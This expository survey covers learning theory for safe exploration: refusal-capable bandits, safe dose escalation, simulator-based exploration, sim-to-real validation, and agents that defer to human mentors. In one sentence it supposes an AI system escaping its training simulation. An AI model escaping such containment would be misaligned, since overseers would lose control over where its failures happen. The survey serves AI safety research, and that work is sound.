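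$$\log\frac{1}{\delta}\ \sum_{i\,\ne\,\text{best}}\frac{1+r_{\text{best}}^2+r_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

The 1 in the numerator reflects the tests usually needed to compare two options, and the other terms reflect the tests needed to find where the safe doses end. Suppose the side effects may not exceed 1, and two drugs give 5 and 4 units of benefit per unit of side effects. The numerator is then $1+25+16=42$, and 41 of that 42 comes from locating the safe doses. The bound applies even to a trial that may use every safe dose from the start, if the limit is unknown. When the drugs are hard to tell apart, the algorithm needs only slightly more tests than the bound, so increasing the dose step by step adds few tests.

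A more realistic version assumes only that side effects rise with the dose at a limited rate and that the benefit never falls. The algorithm then raises the dose by the same rule as in the worked example, with $L=1$. It approaches the highest safe dose but never reaches it. The benefit might jump at that dose, so a drug that looks weak just below it could still be the best one. To rule a drug out, the trial has to test it at that dose or higher. Wang and colleagues therefore permit doses whose side effects exceed the limit by a small chosen amount. Without this allowance, the trial might never identify the best drug, however many patients took part.

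## Acting or refusing when losses have no lower limit

Wang and colleagues could let their drug trial exceed the limit slightly because a small overdose does little harm. But an agent in an unfamiliar situation may be unable to predict how much harm an action could do. Liaw and Plaut study such an agent in the hardest case, where nobody labels actions for it and it can learn about an action only by taking it.

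In this model, the agent sees an input $x_t$ in each of $T$ rounds, a point in $n$-dimensional space drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The agent can refuse, in which case it earns 0 and doesn't learn what acting would have earned. Or it can *commit*, following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns $r(x_t)$, which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the agent observes this reward with random noise. A delivery drone that learned to fly in calm air faces this choice every morning. Staying on the ground means missing a day's deliveries without learning how it would have flown, but a crash could be a far greater loss.

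Two assumptions make learning possible. The first is that the reward for committing has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, so similar inputs earn similar rewards. The second is that $r(0)$ is positive. The origin represents the inputs the policy was trained on, and distance from it measures how unfamiliar an input is, as wind speed does for the drone. Regret compares each of the agent's choices with the better of 0 and $r(x_t)$.

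### Why caution is necessary and sometimes not enough

Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can be infinitely costly. Suppose that $r(x) = 1 - L\lVert x\rVert$ and that the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite. If an algorithm always commits in the first round, its expected regret from that round alone is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[0-(1-L\lVert x_1\rVert)\big] = L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_1\rVert - 1 = \infty.$$

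Every input is at a finite distance, so the loss in any one run is finite. The average loss is infinite because distant inputs don't become rare fast enough. In the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, half of all inputs are within 1 unit of the origin and only about 1 in 1,600 is more than 1,000 units away. But inputs between 10 and 100 units away add about 1.5 to the average distance, and each further tenfold range adds about 1.5 more.

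By the same argument, the loss is still infinite if the algorithm refuses for a fixed number of rounds before its first trial, or commits in the first round only with some fixed probability. To avoid this, its decision to commit has to depend on how far away the input is.

Caution has a limit of its own, however. Suppose that every input is at distance exactly $T$ from the origin, and compare two possible reward functions, $r^-(x)=1-L\lVert x\rVert$ and $r^+(x)=1$. Both satisfy the assumptions. Until the agent commits for the first time, it sees only zeros under either function, so the probability $q$ that it ever commits is the same for both. If the truth is $r^-$, its first commit costs $LT-1$. If the truth is $r^+$ and it never commits, it loses 1 in every round. The average of its expected regret under the two functions is therefore at least

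$$\tfrac12\big[q(LT-1)+(1-q)T\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\min\{LT-1,\;T\}.$$

Every algorithm therefore has regret that grows in proportion to $T$ under at least one of the functions. With $L=1$ and 1,000 rounds, a single trial leads to a regret of 999 if the policy fails on distant inputs, while refusing in every round leads to a regret of 1,000 if the policy works there. This is Heaven or Hell again, with a safe option that leads to too much regret if the learner uses it forever.

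The result depends on inputs that lie farther away in longer runs. If the distribution stays fixed as the run length $T$ grows, the loss at any given distance eventually becomes small compared with $T$, and the algorithm uses this.

### Refusing far away and experimenting nearby

Liaw and Plaut draw a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divide it into cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$. For a million rounds and one-dimensional inputs, the ball is the interval from $-13.8$ to $13.8$, with about 2,760 bins of width 0.01. For each bin $B$, the agent records the number of commits $k_B$ and their average reward $\hat\mu_B$. When an input arrives, the agent follows three rules.

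1. If the input is outside every bin that touches the ball, refuse.
2. If the input is in a bin where $\hat\mu_B+\gamma(k_B)+L\sqrt{n}\,w<0$, refuse.
3. Otherwise commit, and update the bin's average.

The term $\gamma(k_B)$ allows for noise. It is infinite before the first commit and then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k_B}$. The last term allows for differences in reward within the bin. When the sum is negative, even the most optimistic estimate from the data is a loss, so the agent never commits in that bin again.

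Inside the ball, the agent refuses only where an *upper* confidence bound is below zero, so it tries every new bin at least once and continues until it has enough data to certify harm. SafeOpt, by contrast, acts only where its *lower* confidence bound is above the safety limit, so it avoids an untested point until there is evidence that the point is safe.

The agent will therefore act badly, often many times. Suppose that committing in some bin loses 1 on average, the noise has variance 1, $L=1$ and $T$ is a million. With the standard constant in the noise term, the agent typically needs about 115 trials to give up on the bin. If the average loss is 10, two trials are usually enough. Mildly harmful bins lead to larger total losses. At an average loss of 0.1, the agent needs about 14,000 trials and loses about 1,400 in total.

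The ball guarantees a limit on the damage from any one trial. Reward is positive at the origin and falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so no commit can earn less than $-L(\ln T+\sqrt n\,w)$, or about $-13.8$ in this example. If the agent had to certify inputs as harmless before acting, it would hardly ever act. Even if it knew that $r(0)=0.5$, it could certify only inputs within 0.5 of the origin.

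The radius $\ln T$ depends only on the number of rounds. An agent with a million rounds tries inputs twice as far away as one with a thousand, because it has more time to make up the loss. The formula doesn't specify a unit of distance, so the drone's ball could end at a wind speed of 13.8 kilometers per hour or 13.8 meters per second, which is 3.6 times as fast. The theorem holds with either unit, since constant factors don't change how regret grows with $T$, but anyone flying the drone would have to choose one.

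### What the regret bound guarantees

Let $\sigma^2$ measure the noise, and let $p_{\text{far}}$ be the probability that an input is at least $\ln T$ away from the origin. Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of order

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\cdot T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}\cdot(\sigma^2+L)\;+\;p_{\text{far}}\cdot T.$$ For any fixed distribution of inputs, this grows more slowly than $T$.

The first term is the regret from experimenting inside the ball, and it depends on the bin width $w$. The number of bins grows as $(\ln T/w)^n$, and the agent can lose up to about $1/w$ in each clearly harmful bin before giving up on it. Ignoring logarithms, these losses total up to about $w^{-(n+1)}$, which falls as the bins get wider. But wider bins also average over inputs with quite different rewards. Where the average is close to zero, the agent may never stop committing, and it can lose about $w$ per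 round, or $wT$ in total. Setting $w^{-(n+1)}$ equal to $wT$ gives $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and a regret of about $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$.

All this assumes that the averages in the bins are accurate to within $\gamma$. The assumption fails with probability at most $1/T$, and even then the agent stays inside the ball, so the failure adds only about $1 + L\ln T$ to expected regret.

The second term is the reward lost by refusing outside the ball, which may be 1 each time. This loss is negligible if distant inputs are as rare as in a normal distribution. For the Cauchy distribution, 4.6 percent of inputs are outside the ball when $T$ is a million, so the agent forgoes up to 46,000 units of reward. Halving that share requires doubling $\ln T$, which raises $T$ to a trillion rounds. A designer who knows how quickly the tails thin out can choose a larger ball and do better.

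The first term guarantees nothing for realistic run lengths. The table sets both $L+\sigma^2$ and the unstated constant to one and omits the second term.

| Dimensions $n$ | $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$ for $T=1{,}000{,}000$ | Same, times $(\ln T)^{n+1}$ | Rounds needed before the bound is below $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.9 million | 24 million |
| 10 | 316,000 | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | about $10^{390}$ |

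An agent that always refuses has a regret of at most $T$, since it forgoes at most 1 per round. Even in one dimension, the bound for a million rounds is almost twice this maximum. In ten dimensions the ball contains more than $10^{16}$ bins, so the agent could visit only a tiny fraction of them in a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the result is meaningful mainly in low dimensions, and point out that ordinary Lipschitz bandits have the same exponent.

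Part of the waste seems avoidable, because the algorithm treats each bin separately even though the Lipschitz constant would let it infer something about neighboring bins. Liaw and Plaut suggest using this information and enlarging the trusted region around bins that turn out to be good, much as SafeOpt does. The agent must also be given $L$, the noise level and $T$ in advance. The standard trick of restarting with ever longer runs removes the need for $T$, but Liaw and Plaut leave removing the other two requirements for future work.

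Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a deeper limitation. No error in this model is irreparable in the ordinary sense, because any finite loss averages out over a long enough run. They suggest modeling catastrophes as trap states instead.

### How the algorithm performs in simulation

The paper's appendix contains small simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds, each repeated ten times. Inputs come from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing is either 1 everywhere, so the policy works on all inputs, or $1-|x|$, so it works only near the origin. Liaw and Plaut compare their algorithm with always committing, always refusing, and a standard Lipschitz bandit algorithm that explores without regard to distance.

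When the reward is 1 everywhere, the cautious algorithm and the standard one both do well. When the reward is $1-|x|$ and inputs are normally distributed, the standard algorithm still succeeds, because inputs far enough from zero to cause large losses are very rare. With the same reward but Cauchy-distributed inputs, the standard algorithm has enormous regret, while the cautious one learns where to commit.

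A rough calculation shows why the standard and cautious algorithms differ. Over 500,000 rounds with Cauchy-distributed inputs, an agent that knew the reward function would earn about 140,000. In about nine runs out of ten, at least one input is so far away that committing on it once would lose more than 140,000. The standard algorithm commits on that input because it has never tried the input's bin before. The cautious algorithm refuses beyond a distance of about 13, so it can never lose much more than 12 in one round.

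These simulations illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it. They are one-dimensional and use a reward function that fits the Lipschitz assumption exactly. They also include no other risk-sensitive algorithm, because Liaw and Plaut found none that allowed a fair comparison. The results still suggest that the bound is far too pessimistic in one dimension.

### Discarding unsafe actions after a limited number of trials

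If each accident does limited damage, an agent doesn't need the ball and can test every action. Castellano and colleagues take this approach for a bandit with finitely many actions, each of which causes damage with its own unknown probability.

In the strictest version, an action is safe only if it never causes damage. The agent discards an action the first time it causes damage, so it never discards a safe one. An unsafe action that causes damage with probability $p$ lasts for $1/p$ trials on average. Every unsafe action that the agent keeps trying eventually causes exactly one accident, so ten unsafe actions cause at most ten accidents, however long the agent runs. That may be acceptable if each accident only dents a bumper.

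If some damage is tolerable, one accident is not enough to condemn an action. Suppose the designer allows a damage rate of up to $\mu$. After each trial, the agent computes how much more probable the action's record would be at a damage rate of $\mu$ than at a lower rate $\mu-\varepsilon$. It discards the action when this ratio reaches $1/\alpha$. The expected number of trials for an unsafe action is then at most

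$$1+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The function $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates. An action with a damage rate of $\mu-\varepsilon$ or less has probability at least $1-\alpha$ of never being eliminated. The test provides no guarantee for actions with rates in between.

With $\mu=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is about 112 trials per unsafe action. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01, so that the agent wrongly discards at most 1 percent of clearly safe actions, doubles the bound to 224. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 instead raises it to about 910. Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 actions with damage rates between 0 and 20 percent, and the average number of trials at the first settings was below the bound.

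The number of unsafe trials is finite because the agent only has to collect enough evidence against the bad actions, and it gains that evidence whenever it tries them. It does not have to confirm that an action is safe or rank the safe ones. Most bandit algorithms have the harder task of finding the best action, which requires an agent to keep checking the others, and the number of checks grows with $\log T$.

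In an MDP the damage may come several steps after the action that made it inevitable. The algorithm in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ the smallest nonzero probability of any transition, and $\ell$ the longest delay before damage can appear. The expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe action is at most

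$$(\ell+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\ln(SA+1).$$

With 100 states, four actions, $\rho=0.1$ and a delay of five steps, that is about 144,000 trials, and the bound allows all of them to be unsafe. The proof also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

### Making the mistakes before deployment

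A simulator also removes the main objection to unsafe trials, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post describing an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, presents a learning model that separates exploration from deployment. During exploration, the learner may choose catastrophic options and see the consequences, because the options are simulated or because human overseers evaluate them without carrying them out. The learner then picks one policy to deploy, and that policy must almost never cause a catastrophe.

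Even harmless trials can be too numerous. Suppose there are $K$ policies, rewards are at most $b$, and a policy's score is its reward minus its probability of catastrophe divided by a small tolerance $\tau$. A standard algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{K\,(b+1/\tau)^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

trials to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best score with probability $1-\delta$. With ten policies, $b=1$, $\tau=10^{-6}$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about $3\times10^{15}$. Catastrophic inputs may be so rare that the learner would wait a very long time to see one.

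The post addresses this by drawing test inputs from a guess about where each policy fails. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every input at least $1/a$ times its probability among the policy's actual catastrophes. The learner corrects for the oversampling and caps the penalty at a level that no nearly optimal policy can reach. This replaces $1/\tau$ in the formula with $a(\epsilon+b)$. With $a=100$, the number of trials falls to about 37 million, and the chosen policy's probability of catastrophe is at most about one in a million per input.

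This makes the number of trials independent of how small $\tau$ is, provided someone can supply the guess. The post notes that a guess with a grain of truth for every policy may be very hard to find. It also assumes that some available policy never risks a catastrophe and that the learner knows which inputs it will meet after deployment. If an AI system could escape from its training simulation, failures during exploration would no longer be harmless.

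Simulators are inaccurate, so a policy that is safe in simulation may not be safe in reality. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Dejavu, a method that tests a policy after training it in simulation and before deploying it. Dejavu estimates the candidate policy's real-world cost without running it. The estimate uses records of a safe baseline policy already in operation, and gives more weight to episodes in which the baseline acted as the candidate would. Dejavu deploys the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the limit.

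With a bad simulator, Dejavu rejects more candidates or needs more real data, but its safety guarantee is no weaker. The method divides a fixed probability of failure among all the tests it will ever run, so the guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of deployments. Tangri and Calliess tested it on three simulated tasks, setting the allowed probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy at 10 percent and deliberately making the training simulators optimistic. Dejavu met its guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

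The test is informative only when the candidate resembles the baseline. The weights multiply from step to step, so if the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of ten actions in a row, that episode gets a weight of 1,024. If the baseline never takes some action, its records contain nothing about that action. The test also assumes a known maximum loss per step, which doesn't exist when losses are unbounded.

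An agent without a simulator can learn one. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent tries potentially unsafe behavior only inside a learned model of the environment. In the real environment, a known safe policy takes over before the agent's estimated cost exceeds its budget.

A follow-up post, *Online Learning 3*, drops the division into separate phases. In each round the learner chooses a policy and the probability with which it will explore rather than deploy. It sees the policy's reward and risk only when it explores, and earns the reward only when it deploys. Exploring is therefore a refusal that provides information, as in KWIK learning but not in Liaw and Plaut's model. With this feedback the learner can handle even inputs chosen by an adversary. Over $T$ rounds, its regret and its number of exploration rounds both grow as $T^{5/6}$, or about 100,000 each in a million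 rounds, ignoring constants.

To achieve this, the learner needs estimates of how often to check each policy for catastrophic risk. These estimates must never be too low, and their total can be too high by at most a constant factor. According to the post, producing them would probably take a great deal of data, perhaps with labels from simulations or human operators. The post also points out that a self-driving car in traffic, unlike many AI systems, can't avoid catastrophe by doing nothing.

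## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A self-driving car in traffic can't just stop acting, but it can hand control to a human driver and learn by watching what the driver does. The driver is a *mentor*, a person or policy that acts for the agent on request and whose actions the agent observes. A KWIK learner also learns when it refuses, but it receives only a label, and nobody acts on its behalf.

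### What happens to an agent that explores alone

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a reason for leaving exploration to someone else. In its setting, an agent acts forever without resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The environment may follow any probabilities that a computer could calculate, and these may depend on the whole history. The *value* of a policy at some moment is the average reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its value approaches the best value attainable from its current position, with probability 1. Because the comparison is with what is attainable from the current position, an agent can meet this standard even after getting permanently trapped where no policy earns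 any reward.

The theorem's only assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any event you can name either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan would, with probability at least a fixed $\varepsilon>0$, cause the event within a set number of steps.

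If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either it happens or, from some point on, the agent has no recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing many other abilities. They acknowledge that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

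The proof shows that the agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it tries some plan 50 times and then never tries it again. Its experience also fits an environment that matches the true one until the 51st trial and then gives the maximum reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop after 50 trials, or after any other number. It must also keep trying plans that might destroy it, and if every attempt carries at least some fixed risk of destruction, one of them eventually will destroy it. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the best value only on average over time.

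The theorem is best read as an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability may sensibly stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 afterward. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another trial then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent should stop, even though it may miss the higher reward. The theorem also doesn't rule out milder exploration. People try unfamiliar dishes without knowing whether they will like them, because they are confident that the food isn't poisonous. An agent could do the same once it had a good enough model of the world, but it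 would first have to get that model safely.

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run it collects at least as much reward as the mentor. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 percent of steps and collected more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

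Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's actions, but it can still destroy itself by acting on its own mistaken beliefs. The theory also gives no rate at which Mentee's requests for help become rarer.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, address both problems in a simpler setting, where the only aim is to avoid catastrophe. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who then acts according to a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole run is therefore the product

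$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes these payoffs. A driver who gets home safely knows that there was no crash, but not how likely one was.

Regret $R$ is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the logarithm of the agent's, so the agent's chance is $e^{-R}$ times the mentor's. Most learning theory aims for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, but that is far too weak here. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a catastrophe risk of $1/\sqrt T$ in each round. The agent's total regret is about $\sqrt T$, which meets that goal. Yet with 10,000 rounds the risk is 1 percent per round, and the chance of getting through all of them is less than 1 in $10^{43}$. Even a total regret of 1, however long the run, leaves only a 37 percent chance.

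Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows. If the mentor is perfect, each risk adds to regret, so the total cannot fall during a run. Instead, an agent preparing for a million rounds must end with less total regret than one preparing for a thousand, which it can do by choosing stricter settings from the start. The number of questions must also grow more slowly than $T$, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

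To learn anything about inputs on which it hasn't asked, the agent needs some way to transfer what it has seen. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The assumption is that using the mentor's action from a similar input is almost as safe as using the mentor's action for the current one. If a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe. If the danger rises sharply between those two sizes, the assumption can still hold, but only if the distance measure treats the two spots as very different.

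### Why a mentor is not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of rounds may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two actions and random inputs between 0 and 1. They divide the interval into many short sections and flip a coin for each to decide which action is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. The risk is largest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its ends, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in the one before it.

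Suppose there are 100 million rounds, a million sections and 10,000 questions, and that $L=1$. The agent never asks in at least 99 percent of the sections, so it can only guess there, and it takes the wrong action in nearly 50 million rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 4 million, but with so many of them the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 240,000, compared with 100 percent for the mentor.

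The proof needs enough sections that the agent cannot ask in most of them, but not so many that the risks become too small to matter. It therefore sets the number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds. This is always possible if questions become rarer in longer runs, and regret then grows without limit.

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that satisfies one of two conditions:

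- the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs;
- the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that an adversary may choose only the distribution of each input, and no region may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

Thresholds on a line have infinite Littlestone dimension because an adversary can keep choosing inputs ever closer to the boundary, so they need the second condition. These conditions are standard for learning when errors are harmless. The main result is that they are also enough when errors can be catastrophic, if the agent has a mentor and local generalization holds.

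### When to act and when to ask

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the mentor's class. In each round it proceeds as follows.

1. With a fixed probability $p$, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Look for the nearest recorded input on which the mentor took that same action. If it is close enough, take the action.
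4. If it is not, ask the mentor and record the answer.

Whether an input counts as familiar depends on the proposed action. Suppose the agent has recorded that the doctor ignored a 3 mm spot and ordered a biopsy for a 9 mm one. If the chosen policy proposes ignoring a new 8.9 mm spot, the agent asks the doctor, because the nearest spot that the doctor ignored differs by 5.9 mm. The 9 mm spot is much closer in size, but it doesn't count here because the doctor ordered a biopsy for it.

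The random questions limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance test limits the damage when it does. If the agent wrongly ignores a spot, the doctor has ignored a similar one, so by local generalization the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two spots. The agent needs a cutoff distance but not the value of $L$.

For inputs with $n$ dimensions, Plaut and colleagues choose the cutoff so that regret is at most about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. In one dimension with a million rounds, the cutoff is 0.0001 and the agent asks at random in 10 percent of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk. Total regret is then at most about 0.01, so the agent is about 99 percent as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe. It asks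 about 100,000 questions at random, and unfamiliar inputs add only about 10,000 more if the inputs span an interval of length 1. Including the logarithmic factor raises the regret bound to about 0.14, which would still make the agent about 87 percent as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe.

The bounds are much worse in higher dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the agent asks roughly 720,000 questions and the regret bound is 0.52, which guarantees only about 60 percent of the mentor's chance. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take $10^{42}$ rounds.

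### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent may avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions could also earn high reward while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) proves that it can. There, Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and never reset the agent. They measure regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$.

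The proof builds the agent in three steps, each of which reduces a harder problem to one already solved.

Any standard learner designed to receive the correct action in every round can instead ask a mentor at random in $k$ of the $T$ rounds on average, and learn only from those rounds. If it would make at most $R(k)$ errors in $k$ rounds with full feedback, it makes at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ errors in expectation over all $T$ rounds.

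The second step adds the distance test, with cutoff $\varepsilon$. Each error now adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, so the expected total is at most $L\varepsilon\cdot\frac{T}{k}R(k)$. The agent must also ask about unfamiliar states, and the number of these questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^n$.

The third step is to show that the same agent, unchanged, earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of reaching each next state. When the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, those probabilities differ only slightly from what they would be under the mentor's action for the current state. Each error therefore gives the agent only a small chance of leaving the path the mentor would have taken. If these chances add up to 3 percent over the whole run, the agent's states at any given step are distributed almost like the mentor's,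 and it loses at most about 3 percent of the maximum total reward. More precisely, regret in the MDP is at most $T+1$ times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. The regret for avoiding catastrophe therefore has to vanish, because if it stayed constant, the bound on lost reward would grow in proportion to $T$.

The final bounds on reward regret and on the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. In one dimension with a million steps, that is about 32,000 units of lost reward and 32,000 questions. The earlier algorithm needed three times as many questions because its analysis allowed about $1/p^2$ errors when the agent asks with probability $p$. The new analysis uses the fact that some policy in the class always matches the mentor, which reduces the number of errors to about $1/p$. But in ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000, more than half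 the maximum.

### Asking less by reasoning about possible worlds

An agent may need to ask far fewer questions if it starts with a list of possible worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies MDPs with finitely many states and actions, where the agent has finitely many hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") behaves in it. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability.

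The agent periodically samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, this certifies the action as safe whichever of them is true, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor and observes what the advisor does. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability becomes very low, so it has a small risk of discarding the true one.

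Kosoy measures the agent's regret against the best possible policy, even though its advisor may be poor. For example, if every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random meets the conditions, and an agent that always delegated would never improve. For a planning horizon of $h$ steps, regret grows as $h^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $h^{1/4}$. With a horizon of a million steps, that is about 32,000 units of lost reward and 32 delegations. However, the worst-case bounds on both also contain a factor of $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and the bound on regret at this horizon exceeds the maximum possible loss.

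Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make much weaker assumptions about the world. Their agent considers an infinite list of world-models, which may have infinitely many states. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its beliefs, such as 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It defers to the mentor if, under a world-model and a mentor-model sampled from its beliefs, the mentor would earn sufficiently more than this worst-case value. It also defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

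This pessimism makes the agent reluctant to cause anything unprecedented. Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. One of the agent's models matches the true world except that opening the valve reduces all later rewards to zero. As long as the valve stays shut, this model and the true one make identical predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other. If the agent considers this model, opening the valve has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to know about the valve, and the same argument applies to any unprecedented event that a sufficiently simple program could detect.

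Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true world and $c$ the ratio of the twin's prior probability to it. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

With $w$ at one in a million and $c$ at one in a thousand, keeping this chance below 1 percent requires $1-\beta$ to be $10^{-11}$, a level of pessimism far above 95 percent. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the probability of the true world before the agent starts acting. Their agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of asking the mentor approaches zero, but they don't give a rate for this decline. If the probability fell as $1/\ln t$, the agent would still ask 7 percent of the time after a million steps.

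| Agent | What it assumes about the world | What it assumes about the mentor | Standard for reward | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, in MDPs | Similar states call for similar actions | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class | The mentor | About $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Kosoy | One of finitely many known MDPs | Avoids all traps and is sometimes optimal | The best policy | About $h^{1/4}$, times a factor for the number of hypotheses |
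| Cohen and Hutter | One of an infinite list of models | One of an infinite list of policies | At least the mentor, eventually | No bound, but the probability of asking falls to zero |

Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian agents like these must update their beliefs over all the possible worlds, which is impractical unless the set of worlds is simple. Cohen and Hutter agree that their agent is practical only with very simple models, and offer it as an ideal for others to approximate. The agent in the MDP paper has a similar problem, because listing a finite set of policies that approximates the mentor's policy class takes a lot of computation.

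### Costly, fallible and absent mentors

In high dimensions, Plaut and colleagues' agents ask so often that a mentor would have to do most of the task, because each agent starts with no knowledge and must ask questions across the whole space. A set of recorded demonstrations could replace many of these questions, which Plaut and colleagues suggest for future work. They also argue that help is most practical where someone, such as a backup driver or a senior surgeon, already supervises the machine. Liaw and Plaut study agents that must refuse without a mentor because they regard mentors as costly or impractical at scale.

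A mentor can also be wrong. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should pursue the application. That policy is reasonable, but it means the theorem guarantees at most that the agent is as safe as its mentor.

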